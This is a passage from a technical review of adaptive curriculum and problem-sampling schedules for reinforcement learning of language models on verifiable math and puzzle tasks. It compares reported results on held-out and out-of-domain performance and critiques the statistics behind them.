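The tanh function is almost a straight line near zero and levels off at ±1, which prevents very large jumps in the target. The target rises by 5 points if the policy solves 55% of the batch, rises by 27 if it solves 80%, and falls by 19 if it solves 30%. It settles where the policy solves half of the batch.

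Shi and colleagues trained two models on three sets of 10,000 competition problems, one mostly hard, one mostly easy and one evenly mixed. Averaged over these six settings, final accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 43.4% with AdaRFT and 41.2% with ordinary PPO. Removing problems that the model solved at most 10% or at least 90% of the time gave 41.4%, and a fixed schedule that raised difficulty linearly gave 41.0%. AdaRFT had the highest accuracy in all six settings. Its lead over ordinary PPO was 2.2 to 3.9 points on the hard and mixed sets but less than a point on the easy set, which is within the usual fluctuation between evaluations.

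The fixed schedule seems to have failed because it made the problems harder faster than the policy improved. On the smaller model, the average reward began well above 0.5, then fell below it and kept falling. A slower fixed schedule might have done better, but Shi and colleagues tested only one. They also tried target rewards of 0.2, which keeps the policy on harder problems, and 0.8, which keeps it on easier ones, and both did worse than 0.5.

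### Keeping a running estimate for each problem

A program can also track every problem separately, as *FG-ExPO* (Lin, Gong and colleagues, 2026) does with a running estimate of each problem's success rate.

1. Every problem starts with an estimate of 0.5.
2. The program draws 256 problems, each with a probability proportional to exp(−(estimate − 0.5)²/(2σ²)). This is a bell curve of width σ centred on a success rate of one half.
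3. The policy writes eight rollouts for each problem, and the new estimate is 0.9 × the old estimate + 0.1 × the share of correct rollouts.

The 0.9 is a smoothing factor. At p = 0.5, the success rate in a single group of eight is typically off by 0.18, while the running estimate, once settled, is off by only about 0.04. But smoothing also makes the estimate slow to change. If the policy learns to solve a problem every time just as training begins, five visits raise the estimate from 0.5 to only 1 − 0.5 × 0.9⁵ = 0.70. The table shows how often the program still draws the problem, relative to one with an estimate of exactly 0.5.

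| Visits since the problem became fully solved | Estimate | Weight at σ = 0.2 | Weight at σ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.70 | 59% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.83 | 27% | 65% |
| 20 | 0.94 | 9% | 46% |
| No limit | 1.00 | 4% | 36% |

All of these visits are wasted, because eight correct rollouts give no gradient. The five visits also take about 330 steps, since the training set has about 17,000 problems and each comes up roughly once every 66 steps.

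Lin and colleagues set the curve's width to 0.35, so even a problem known to be fully solved keeps 36% of the top weight. Their sampler therefore draws medium problems at most 2.8 times as often as any other. This wastes more rollouts than a narrower curve would, but it never drops a problem.

The full method also strengthens the KL penalty as the batch's accuracy rises. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the sampler alone raised average pass@32 on six mathematics benchmarks from 74.0% to 76.3%, and both changes together raised it to 76.7%. With the sampler alone, the model solved four more of the 60 problems in the two AIME contests, but its scores on the other four benchmarks hardly changed. This is weak evidence that the sampler lets the model solve a wider range of problems.

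### Learning which problems pay off

AdaRFT and FG-ExPO both assume that the best problems to train on are those the model solves half the time. Bandit methods instead try to learn from experience which problems are worth training on. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide the plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better.

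Self-Evolving Curriculum (2025) uses a bandit whose arms are groups of problems that a person defines beforehand, for example by difficulty. The payoff is the total size of the advantages that a group produces, so the bandit samples groups that cause large updates more often. The expected absolute advantage peaks at a success rate of p = 0.5, so this bandit also favours medium difficulty. Its payoff also does not measure whether an update helped.

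Gu, Light and colleagues (2026), in *ACTOR-CURATOR*, use estimated improvement as the payoff. A second, smaller language model, the curator, reads a random set of candidate problems and picks the ones to train on. After the update, the program recomputes the probability of each rollout under the new policy. The payoff for a problem is the average, over its rollouts, of

(new probability / old probability) × advantage

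where the advantage is the reward minus the average reward. If half the rollouts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +0.5 and each wrong one −0.5. An update that makes the correct ones 10% more probable and the wrong ones 10% less probable gives a payoff of (1.1 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5)/2 = 0.05, meaning that the estimated success rate has risen by five percentage points. The curator then raises the probability of problems with high payoffs, after dividing each payoff by the chance that the problem was selected.

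The table gives the best scores of a 3-billion-parameter model within 100 training steps.

| Test | Uniform sampling | Self-Evolving Curriculum | Actor-Curator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 44.7% | 58.9% | 62.1% |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 35.1% | 36.0% | 37.6% |
| ARC-1D (pattern puzzles) | 26.7% | 27.9% | 36.4% |
| MATH-500 | 83.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 20.0% | 30.0% |

Actor-Curator clearly helped on Countdown and ARC-1D. Its lead on AIME was two problems, and uniform sampling scored higher on MATH-500. These are peak scores, so they can't show whether a curriculum prevents a later decline.

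The payoff is a concern because it measures improvement on the problem that the policy has just trained on, using the same rollouts that produced the update. It would be high for a problem whose answers the policy simply memorises, and low for one that mainly helps with other problems. Estimating the payoff on a few held-out problems would be closer to what a trainer wants, but much noisier.

Gu and colleagues also prove that over T steps, the curator's total shortfall relative to the best choice of problems grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3) × V^(1/3), where V is the sum over steps of the largest change in any problem's payoff. If payoffs keep changing at a steady rate, V grows in proportion to T, and so does the limit. The guarantee is therefore useful only when payoffs change more and more slowly.

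### Thompson sampling over difficulty bins

Running estimates for single problems fail when the training set is large and the run is short. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a training set of 37,970 mathematics problems. At eight problems per step, a 250-step run has 2,000 draws, so most problems are never drawn. The method therefore pools problems instead of keeping a separate estimate for each.

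1. Before training, the model attempts every problem eight times, and the program sorts the problems into nine bins by the number of correct answers.
2. For each bin, the program keeps an estimate of the standard deviation of rewards within a group, along with its uncertainty about that estimate.
3. To fill a place in the batch, it draws one random number per bin from a normal distribution with that mean and uncertainty. It takes the bin with the largest number and picks a problem from it at random.
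4. After the policy has answered, the program moves the bin's estimate towards the observed value and reduces its uncertainty. The uncertainty of unused bins slowly grows.

This method of choosing by random draws is called Thompson sampling. The draw for a bin with an uncertain estimate is sometimes high, so the program occasionally tries that bin even when its estimate is low. All estimates start at 0.30. A group with four correct rollouts out of eight has a standard deviation of 0.5 and raises its bin's estimate to 0.34, while a group with none correct lowers it to 0.23.

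Koyluoglu compared Thompson sampling with uniform sampling in ten combinations of problems per step and rollouts per problem, tuning the learning rate separately for each method because the best rate could differ between them, as it did in four of the ten. Accuracy on 500 held-out problems was 37.5% before training. The best uniform setting reached 41.6% and the best Thompson setting 42.9%, though the average gain over the ten combinations was only 0.64 points. The model trained with Thompson sampling was more reliable, solving 15.1% of problems in all 16 attempts against 14.2% with uniform sampling, but it did not solve more problems at least once (75.0% against 75.5%).

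Most of the benefit may also come from selecting problems at all, rather than from following the model's progress. With eight problems and eight rollouts per step, uniform sampling reached 40.2% and Thompson sampling 42.3%. Dropping problems that the untrained model always or never solved, with no later adjustment, reached 41.2%, and fixed weights for the bins reached 41.6%. Thompson sampling's lead of 0.7 to 1.0 points over these two fixed methods is about the size of the noise when comparing two runs with two others. DAPO's filter, which follows the model exactly because it uses fresh rollouts, reached 42.5% but had to generate 2.1 times as many rollouts.

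Koyluoglu continued two of the combinations to 1,000 steps. Thompson sampling led uniform sampling by 2.0 and 2.1 points at step 250, but by an average of only 1.3 and 1.1 points between steps 600 and 1,000, because it lost a little accuracy while uniform sampling gained a little. We would expect this if concentrating on informative problems helps most early in training. But Koyluoglu chose these two combinations because they had shown the largest gains, so the lead would probably have shrunk somewhat anyway.

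### Scheduling topics as well as difficulty

Difficulty bins ignore subject matter, but *Learning at the Right Pace* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) schedules problems by both subject matter and difficulty. It clusters problems that the model represents similarly, then draws from each cluster in proportion to the policy's recent success on it. Three clusters with success rates of 60%, 30% and 10% would therefore move towards 60%, 30% and 10% of the draws.

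Within a cluster, the program keeps a small set of active problems, a kind of curriculum buffer, beginning with the easiest. If the policy succeeds in about half of its attempts at a problem, the problem stays. If it succeeds more often, the program replaces the problem with the next harder one in the cluster, and if it succeeds less often, with the next easier one.

A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model trained this way averaged 28.1% on seven benchmarks, compared with 21.6% for GRPO, and its pass@16 rose from 57.9% to 61.7%. The gains extended to science questions, although all the training problems were in mathematics. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science with four options per question, accuracy rose from 20.1% to 27.3%. Guessing would give 25%, but the untrained model scored 12.6%, which suggests that it often failed to give a valid answer. Much of the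 gain may come from giving valid answers more often.

### One step harder than medium

Most of these methods aim at medium difficulty. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, from October 2026, tests whether staying there gives the best final model. It trained a small set of weights added to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using GSM8K. The policy generated eight rollouts per problem, and only problems in the active difficulty band were used to update those weights.

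The five overlapping bands cover problems with 5–7, 4–6, 3–5, 2–4 and 1–3 correct rollouts out of eight. One schedule stayed on the medium band (3–5) throughout. A staged schedule started with the easiest band and moved to the next one when accuracy on 128 reserved problems had not improved for 100 updates. Each later stage began from the best checkpoint of the previous one. The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test set for three random seeds.

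| Training | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 64.6% | 64.1% | 64.6% | 64.4% |
| Fixed order from easy to hard | 65.4% | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.2% |
| Medium band throughout | 64.6% | 64.2% | 64.7% | 64.5% |
| Staged, up to 2–4 correct | 65.6% | 65.4% | 66.8% | 65.9% |
| Staged, then 100 updates on 1–3 correct | 63.5% | 64.0% | 64.6% | 64.1% |

Staying on the medium band did no better than ordinary GRPO, although it selects the problems with the strongest signal at every step. Going one band harder gave the best result with every seed. The comparison favours the other methods, because the first three rows show the best test score from each run, while the fourth shows the score of a checkpoint chosen without using the test set.

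This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty, because the staged run returned to its best checkpoint after every stage and the medium run never did. Test accuracy in the medium runs changed by as much as 2.9 points between neighbouring checkpoints, so returning to a good one may explain part of the staged run's 1.4-point lead. The fixed order, which never re-estimates anything, came within 0.7 points of the staged schedule.

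After a further step, test accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.2 points with all three seeds, and accuracy on the reserved problems fell by 5 to 7 points, far more than measurement noise. But accuracy on the reserved problems also fell when training continued on the 2–4 band, by 9 and 12 points with seeds 1 and 3 within 100 updates of the chosen checkpoint. Too many updates, rather than the change of band, may therefore have caused the drops. A fair test would compare test accuracy after 100 more updates on each of the two bands from the same checkpoint.

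Reward variance can't explain the results, because it is the same in the easiest and hardest bands. But training on the hardest band mostly reinforces rare successes, some of them lucky, while training on the easiest band mostly penalises rare mistakes.

### A curriculum that runs backwards through an answer

A policy that almost always fails a long problem from the beginning may succeed half the time from a point midway through a correct solution. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, therefore choose partial answers instead of whole problems. They ask which choice makes the policy update least noisy for a fixed number of rollouts. If every starting point has updates of similar scale, the answer is to sample each one in proportion to

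how often the policy reaches it × standard deviation of the reward from there

This rule produces an order of difficulty without anyone planning it. In a small maze, it samples mostly squares near the goal at first. Once the policy always succeeds from those squares, the variance there falls to zero, and the sampling moves back towards the start.

The practical version, VSR, stores partial answers from recent successful rollouts. It estimates the chance of success from each point in an answer as rising linearly from the problem's success rate at the beginning to 1 at the end. For a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time, the estimate reaches one half 44% of the way through, so VSR favors restarting there. When the success rate rises to 40%, the favored point moves back to 17% of the way through, and at 50% it is the beginning.

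This reverse curriculum and the staged schedule both end with harder tasks, but they differ in how hard those tasks are for the current policy. The reverse curriculum always favours tasks that the policy has an even chance of solving, as the medium-band run did. That target comes from minimising the noise in a single update, which doesn't guarantee the best model after hundreds of updates. If the result from *A Step Harder* holds up, the tasks that minimise this noise are a little too easy to produce the best model.

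The experiments with VSR directly tested whether a schedule has to keep up with the policy. On BabyAI, a set of games in which an agent follows instructions in a grid of rooms, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 30.4% of the time without VSR and 47.6% with it. With a store that was filled once and never updated, the model led at first, then levelled off and ended at 36.7%. Updating the store but choosing from it at random gave 46.1%. Updating the store therefore mattered far more than ranking its contents by variance, although the frozen store was tested in only one run. Over three runs each, ranking raised the average from 44.0% to 48.2%.

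VSR also addresses a case of overfitting to informative problems. When Wang, Liu and Wang trained two models with GRPO on 1,000 hard mathematics problems, the training reward climbed but validation accuracy stayed flat, and both models ended slightly below where they had started. They attribute this to the policy training repeatedly on the handful of problems that produced mixed rewards. VSR raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter model from 15.7% to 19.1%, whereas GRPO lowered it to 15.4%. Part of the gain came from the stronger model DeepSeek R1, whose partial solutions were in the store at the start. Restarting from such solutions at random gave 17.1%.

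### Problems that the schedule stops seeing

Adaptive schedules update their estimates only for the problems they sample, so an estimate that is too low can stay low. Suppose the policy fails a hard problem on its first 20 visits under FG-ExPO's rule. With a width of 0.2, the estimate falls to 0.06 and the weight to 9% of its maximum. If practice on other problems then raises the true success rate to one half, the problem becomes one of the most informative in the set. But the schedule may draw it only once in about 700 steps, and one visit with four successes raises the estimate only to 0.10. The published width of 0.35 keeps the weight at 46%, which largely avoids this.

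The cluster rule in *Learning at the Right Pace* has a similar weakness. The probability of sampling a cluster with no successes falls towards zero, and its recorded success rate can't rise without new attempts. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues stop sampling from a cluster once every problem in it has been sampled, until the next pass through the data. The successful clusters run out first, so the others are then sampled.

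Thompson sampling is supposed to solve this problem by growing more uncertain about a bin while it goes unused, but at Koyluoglu's settings the uncertainty grows very slowly. After five all-wrong groups, a bin's estimate is 0.125 with an uncertainty of 0.064. To beat medium bins at around 0.45, it needs a draw five standard deviations above its mean. After 250 steps without use, it still needs a draw four standard deviations above. In practice, the method almost never sampled the problems that the untrained model had failed eight times, which made up 34% of the training set. AdaRFT is stricter, since it cannot draw a problem far from the target difficulty until the target moves closer.

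Small groups add another error, because a few lucky successes can make a hard problem look medium. AdaRFT is least affected because it averages the reward over 1,024 problems, so chance typically moves its target by less than two points on the 100-point scale. But averaging also prevents it from detecting when a single problem has become easier than its score suggests.

Drawing part of every batch uniformly limits all of these failures. Actor-Curator sets a minimum probability for each candidate, and VSR starts some of its rollouts from the original problems. With a 10% uniform share, FG-ExPO would draw each of its 17,000 problems on average at least once every 660 steps or so, however low the problem's estimate. In one of Koyluoglu's runs with eight problems per step, the same share would provide 200 draws, about 70 of them from the never-solved bin. Those 70 draws would be enough to show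 when the bin as a whole becomes useful, but far too few to re-estimate each of its 13,000 problems.

For about half of the problems in that training set, all rollouts get the same reward at the start, so a 10% uniform share would waste only about 5% of the rollouts. Greater variety within a batch may also help directly. Across Koyluoglu's ten combinations, Thompson sampling gained more over uniform sampling when its batches covered more difficulty bins, with a correlation of 0.88. However, deliberately spreading the batches across bins improved accuracy much less than this correlation predicted.

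Drawing a share of the samples uniformly can't make a very hard problem informative, and the policy still learns nothing from most of the extra visits to it. Learning from the failures requires either a different update, such as the one behind Bayesian Boundary Gating, or a starting point closer to the solution, as in VSR.

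## What experiments show about held-out and out-of-domain performance

A schedule should help on problems the policy was not trained on. Researchers test this on harder instances of the training task, other benchmarks in the same subject, or a different subject. Nearly all experiments on schedules use one of the first two.

### Harder puzzles after a curriculum

The strongest results in favour of schedules come from E2H Reasoner, the easy-to-hard method described earlier. Parashar and colleagues trained three models with GRPO on four difficulty levels and reserved a fifth, harder level for testing. In Blocksworld, the training problems needed plans of up to six steps and the reserved ones needed eight. In Countdown, the training puzzles had at most five numbers and the reserved ones had six. In MATH, the reserved problems came from Level 5, the hardest. Every run had 1,600 steps and 12,800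 training samples, and the scores are averages over three seeds.

| Model | Reserved level | Before training | Balanced | Sequential | Self-Evolving Curriculum | Cosine | Best Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Blocksworld | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 7.3% |
| | Countdown | 0.1% | 9.2% | 12.6% | 9.5% | 6.4% | 19.2% |
| | MATH | 8.2% | 25.7% | 25.6% | 26.1% | 28.6% | 27.6% |
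| Llama-3.2-3B | Blocksworld | 0.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 17.6% |
| | Countdown | 0.0% | 2.7% | 4.1% | 18.5% | 0.0% | 24.3% |
| | MATH | 13.6% | 10.2% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 15.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Blocksworld | 0.0% | 14.6% | 20.5% | 18.5% | 22.5% | 23.2% |
| | Countdown | 0.0% | 9.4% | 12.5% | 29.3% | 12.6% | 32.3% |
| | MATH | 20.0% | 36.8% | 36.6% | 37.1% | 38.1% | 37.2% |

The Gaussian schedule beats balanced sampling in all nine rows, by 0.4 to 22.9 points. Its lead is largest on Countdown and smallest on MATH, where the models could solve some of the reserved problems before training. Judging from the scores, the Blocksworld test probably has about 150 problems, so 7.3% against 2.6% would be about 11 problems against four.

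The last column shows the best of three Gaussian settings, chosen by their test scores. If all three were equally good, choosing the highest score would inflate the result by 0.85 standard deviations of the noise on average. That bias can't explain the whole result, because one setting beats balanced sampling in eight of the nine rows. But the other two beat it in only four and two rows, so a poorly chosen schedule can easily be worse than no schedule.

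Some of the figures also conflict. In the paper's full list of settings, the highest score for Qwen2.5-3B on the reserved Countdown puzzles is 19.4%, not 32.3%. The list gives balanced sampling 7.8%, not 9.4%, which is the score for one of the Gaussian settings. The lead in that row may therefore be 12 points rather than 23.

The schedules differ much less on ordinary held-out problems, which are as hard as those in training. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 77.1% on GSM8K with balanced sampling, 78.7% with the best Gaussian setting and 75.7% with the cosine schedule. Dividing the training problems into three levels instead of four raised the cosine score to 79.1%, so differences of this size are weak evidence about which schedule is better.

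### Whether fading out easy tasks prevented overfitting

Parashar and colleagues believe that easy tasks help at first and cause overfitting if they stay too long. One of their ablations tests the first half of this claim. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a balanced mixture of medium and hard Blocksworld problems, it solved none of the hard ones. Adding the easy level didn't change that, but adding the trivial level as well raised the score to 21.1%. The model needed the simplest problems to get started, but the ablation doesn't show that keeping them does harm.

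The cosine schedule comes closer to testing the second half, because it differs from balanced sampling only in the order of the levels. On the reserved levels, it beats balanced sampling in five rows of the table and loses in four, including both puzzles with the Llama model, which solved nothing under the cosine schedule. If too much practice on easy tasks were the cause, balanced sampling should have done at least as badly, since it keeps sampling them throughout training.

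Batches filled with mastered problems may explain more of the poor performance than shortcut learning does. With the cosine schedule, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 15.5% of the medium Blocksworld problems when trained with GRPO and 96.4% when trained with DAPO. DAPO's filter removes mastered problems from the batch but keeps trivial ones with mixed rewards, which could still reinforce a shortcut.

The three Gaussian settings offer weak support for fading out easy problems. The paper labels them with pairs of numbers that appear to give the pace β first and the width σ second. If so, the best setting passes the midpoint between easy and medium after 6% of training and then mixes mostly medium and hard problems. The worst setting moves more slowly and draws almost entirely from one difficulty level at a time. Because pace and width change together, either could explain the difference in performance.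 A better test, which Parashar and colleagues do not report, would keep the Gaussian schedule but hold a fixed share of easy problems until the end, and then compare training scores with held-out scores over time.

Skipping the easy tasks entirely sometimes works best. Qwen2.5-3B trained only on hard Blocksworld problems solved 48.3% of the held-out problems, twice the score of the best Gaussian schedule. The other two models learned nothing from hard problems alone. For these two models, supervised training on worked plans scored higher on held-out Blocksworld problems (16.5% and 37.8%) than any schedule, but it solved no held-out Countdown puzzles.

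### A controlled comparison with no advantage

*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) tested six models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on synthetic problems with exactly controlled difficulty. A linear-depth problem is a chain of small sums, such as working out how much rope Alex has from how much Joshua has. The models trained on chains of one to five steps and were tested on chains of up to 18. In part-whole problems, they had to add as many as 10 quantities in training and as many as 19 in the test. The third task was knights and knaves, a puzzle about who is lying, with three to six characters in training and up to ten in the test.

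The experiment compared five sampling strategies with the same number of updates:

- uniform random sampling
- one level at a time, from easy to hard
- one level at a time, from hard to easy
- widening from the easiest level to all levels
- widening from the hardest level to all levels

No strategy consistently beat random sampling on the harder unseen problems, whether with GRPO, PPO or supervised training. The table gives GRPO accuracy on linear-depth problems of 11 or more steps.

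| Model | Before training | Random | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Over all unseen chain lengths, these four models did about one point better with the easy-to-hard order. On unseen part-whole problems, the two Llama models did 1.6 points worse with it. These differences are too small to interpret. Each level has only 128 test problems, so a score of 0.70 is typically off by four points. Mordig and colleagues also estimate their error bars by resampling test problems, which leaves out the variation between training runs. The results rule out an advantage as large as the one reported for Countdown, but not one of a point or two.

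The evaluation also doesn't measure whether training narrowed the range of answers a model gives. The models gave a single, deterministic answer to each test problem, so a schedule that preserved more variety would not score higher for it.

### What could reconcile the two results

The models differed in how much they could solve before training. Llama 3.2 1B already solved between 39% and 95% of the linear-depth problems at each training level, so random sampling gave it mixed groups from the start. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 4% of the trivial Blocksworld problems and none of the others, so three quarters of a balanced batch gave it no signal at first. A schedule that begins with trivial problems avoids spending those rollouts. The MATH rows in the E2H table fit this account, since the models could already solve some of those problems and the schedules made less difference.

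The part-whole task is a partial counterexample. Llama 3.2 1B initially solved only 4% to 10% of the problems with seven to ten quantities, but the easy-to-hard order didn't help (0.52 against 0.53 for random sampling on the hardest test problems). Five of the nine training levels were easier than these, so random sampling probably supplied enough solvable problems for the model to start learning.

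The amount of training may also matter. A linear-depth run drew about 49,000 problems, nearly four times as many samples as an E2H run, and changed all the model's weights. Parashar and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights at the same learning rate. If their models were still improving when training stopped, a schedule that only speeds up learning would appear to give a better final model.

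Other work supports this distinction. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) tests three curricula that give the policy hints from a stronger model and adjust how much help it gets. On held-out problems without hints, the policy improved faster with the curricula than with plain GRPO, but all four methods reached broadly similar scores by step 1,200. In Koyluoglu's runs, Thompson sampling's lead over uniform sampling also shrank as training continued.

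*Reasoning Gym* (2025) reports a lasting advantage from a curriculum, though on a single task. A 3-billion-parameter model began with three-letter words and moved to longer ones whenever its success rate passed 70% over 20 steps. It learned faster than a model trained on all word lengths at random and finished with higher scores at every length. Unlike the schedules of Mordig and colleagues, this one depended on the model's success rate.

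Which sampling schedule performs best can also depend on the test problems. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, trained a model of 107 million parameters from scratch on synthetic stories about people and objects, then applied GRPO with a fixed total of 220,000 tasks. They varied the number of events the model had to follow and the number of distracting events around them. Averaged over the test grid, uniform mixing improved pass@128 more than a three-stage curriculum, which in turn did better than a six-stage one. The curricula helped on the harder parts of the grid but did worse elsewhere, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to forgetting and to having to adapt to each new stage. A study that tests only the hardest level would miss this loss.

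The same experiment gives some of the clearest evidence that narrow coverage can do harm. On tasks that require inferring earlier events from a later state, training lowered pass@128 below its starting value outside the region covered in training. The decline was statistically significant for six of ten training mixtures. For three other kinds of reasoning, about 50% to 70% of the gains carried over outside that region.

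### When practice on hard problems keeps easy skills alive

Whether a curriculum leads to forgetting depends on how much one level teaches the model about another. Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, measure this under supervised training. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on level i and gⱼ the gradient on level j, their relative transfer is

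(gᵢ · gⱼ) / (gᵢ · gᵢ)

A small training step on level j changes the loss on level i by an amount proportional to gᵢ · gⱼ, and the denominator gives the change from practising level i itself. A value of 0.8 means practice on level j helps level i 80% as much as direct practice would. A negative value means practice on level j harms performance on level i.

They compared an easy-to-hard order, random sampling, and a mixture in which half of each curriculum stage came from all levels at random.

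| Task | Easy to hard | Half curriculum, half random | Random | Transfer-based schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% | 23.1% |
| iGSM (synthetic arithmetic) | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 42.8% |
| KodCode (programming) | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% | 61.9% |

In Sudoku, training on the hardest grids greatly improved performance on easier ones, so the curriculum could drop the easy grids with little loss. Transfer was weaker in the other two tasks. The last column shows results for a method that estimates transfer every 25 steps and brings back the levels that benefit least from training on the current one.

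The explanation is plausible, but the rankings are less certain. The Sudoku test has 1,000 problems and the other two have 200 each. With 200 problems, a score near 60% is typically off by 3.5 points, which is more than the gap between the curriculum and random sampling in programming. The test problems also have the same difficulty range as the training data, so the experiment measures held-out performance rather than transfer to harder problems. Ding and Ye show that a schedule can need to replay easier levels, but they don't show that those levels cause overfitting.

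### Other benchmarks in the same subject

Parashar and colleagues also tested their MATH-trained models on harder mathematics benchmarks. On OlympiadBench, balanced sampling gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a pass@1 of 7.3% and a pass@32 of 33.3%. The Gaussian schedule gave 8.7% and 39.3%, and the cosine schedule gave 10.0% and 40.0%. Llama's pass@32 rose from 22.0% with balanced sampling to 28.6% with the Gaussian schedule and 30.0% with the cosine schedule. The cosine gains are more interesting because the cosine schedule differs from balanced sampling only in order. On AIME 2024, the schedules led in pass@1 by only one or two problems.

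*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise reports in its appendix that a curriculum aimed at problems near the limit of the model's ability improves pass@256 more consistently than plain RLVR, which raised it for some combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it for others. This agrees with the overtraining study described earlier, in which training on unsolved problems preserved pass@256 and training on solved ones tended to reduce it.

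A constant selection rule can also affect transfer. In *CircuitLens*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) examine when it does. They identified 46 attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) whose removal hurt a 7-billion-parameter model more on olympiad-style reasoning than on trivial sums. They then scored about 17,000 mathematics problems by how strongly each activated these heads, and trained models on the top, middle or bottom tenth. They used random tenths as the control and ran five seeds per condition.

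Surprisingly, selecting the problems that activated the heads least gave the best results. Compared with random selection, this raised accuracy by 2.0 points on GSM8K, 2.9 on MinervaMath and 1.6 on OlympiadBench, but lowered it by 0.6 on MATH-500 and 1.6 on AIME 2024.

The effect of selection also depended on the pool. In a second pool, which contained only olympiad problems, the top-ranked, bottom-ranked and random subsets, all of equal size, scored 86.0%, 86.6% and 86.8% on GSM8K. Random selection from this pool beat random selection from the mixed pool by 3.0 points, so the choice of pool mattered more than selection within it. At 1.5 billion parameters, the most strongly activating problems seemed to work best instead, but this reversal is uncertain because the experiment used three seeds and the standard deviation was three points or more on most tests.

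The heads themselves may not matter, because selecting the problems that most activated 46 randomly chosen heads raised the GSM8K score by 1.8 points, almost as much as the best rule did. Each run covered only 58% of its subset in 1,000 steps, so the models had little chance to overfit by repeating problems. The experiment therefore tests which problems transfer but doesn't test how long a trainer can keep using them.

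Across all runs, the correlation between final training reward and test accuracy was −0.18. The best subset ended with a reward of 0.265, while a set that earlier researchers had chosen for its reward history reached 0.775 and did worse than random selection on AIME. A trainer therefore can't choose between datasets by comparing their training rewards. These results don't show that low reward is good, because it partly reflects harder training problems.

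### Data ordering in supervised training

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, studied the effect of problem order alone, without reinforcement learning. They trained three base models on the same 20,000 mathematics problems with worked answers, sorted by each of ten difficulty measures in ascending and descending order, and tested them on one held-out set and four other mathematics benchmarks. No order was best in every case. For Llama 3.1 8B, starting with the problems that need the most reasoning steps raised GSM8K accuracy from 62.5% to 70.9%, while the opposite order lowered it to 60.4%.

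Jia and colleagues conclude that order matters a lot, but their baseline makes this hard to judge. For Mistral 7B, 18 of the 20 orders beat random shuffling on the ASDiv benchmark, and none beat it on MATH. When an order and its reverse both beat a shuffle, the most likely reason is that the shuffled run happened to score low. Each test has 512 problems, so a typical score has about two points of noise, and the best of 20 orders will look good partly by luck.

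Supervised results may not carry over to RLVR. In supervised training, a worked answer gives a training signal even when the model can't solve the problem, so the main argument for starting with easy problems doesn't apply. Mordig and colleagues found that, regardless of problem order, supervised training on solution traces could make a model worse at harder problems, while GRPO generally made it better.

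### Tests in a different subject

Very few experiments compare a schedule with random sampling on a subject other than the one used in training. The main example is in *Learning at the Right Pace*, where a model trained on mathematics beat GRPO on graduate-level science questions but scored little better than guessing.

Other experiments test models outside the subject they were trained on, but don't test a sampling schedule. *Implicit Actor Critic Coupling via a Supervised Learning Framework for RLVR* (2025) trains an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tests it on coding and science. The model does better there than models trained with PPO and GRPO, but this comparison is between training algorithms. Plyusov and colleagues' weighting of hard problems also helped outside mathematics, but the weighting rule stayed the same throughout training. These results suggest that the choice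 of data and updates can affect performance in other subjects, but don't show that changing the selection over time does.

### The missing three-way comparison

The direct way to test annealing would be to train three otherwise identical models. The first would train on high-signal problems throughout, the second would start with them and move gradually to uniform sampling, and the third would use uniform sampling from the start. A search found no such experiment with a correct verifier and out-of-domain tests.

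The closest result in RLVR comes from the *VI-CuRL* experiment described earlier, in which only the widening schedule prevented a collapse. The experiment included all three conditions, but it rewarded low entropy instead of correct answers, and its tests were in mathematics. Mordig and colleagues compare widening with uniform sampling under a correct verifier, but they have no run that keeps the narrow selection. They also select by difficulty rather than by the current learning signal.

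*Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares random sampling, two fixed filters that remove easy questions, and an adaptive curriculum that replaces mastered questions with harder ones. Using 13,100 questions per epoch instead of 100,000, the curriculum beat random sampling and matched both filters. A larger version beat all of them, but it drew on a pool of 461,000 questions, so more varied data could explain the gain. This curriculum also moves towards harder questions rather than returning to uniform sampling.

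*Evolutionary Curriculum Learning Improves Biological Sequence Modeling* (2026) includes all three conditions, but it doesn't involve language models or reinforcement learning. The method first trains on groups of closely related biological sequences, then widens the groups. On a test involving the protein p53, widening the groups beat uniform sampling. Keeping them narrow did worse than uniform sampling with all five seeds, by an average of 0.033 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Advocates of annealing would expect this pattern, but the experiment doesn't show whether RLVR behaves the same way.

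### Weak points in the comparisons

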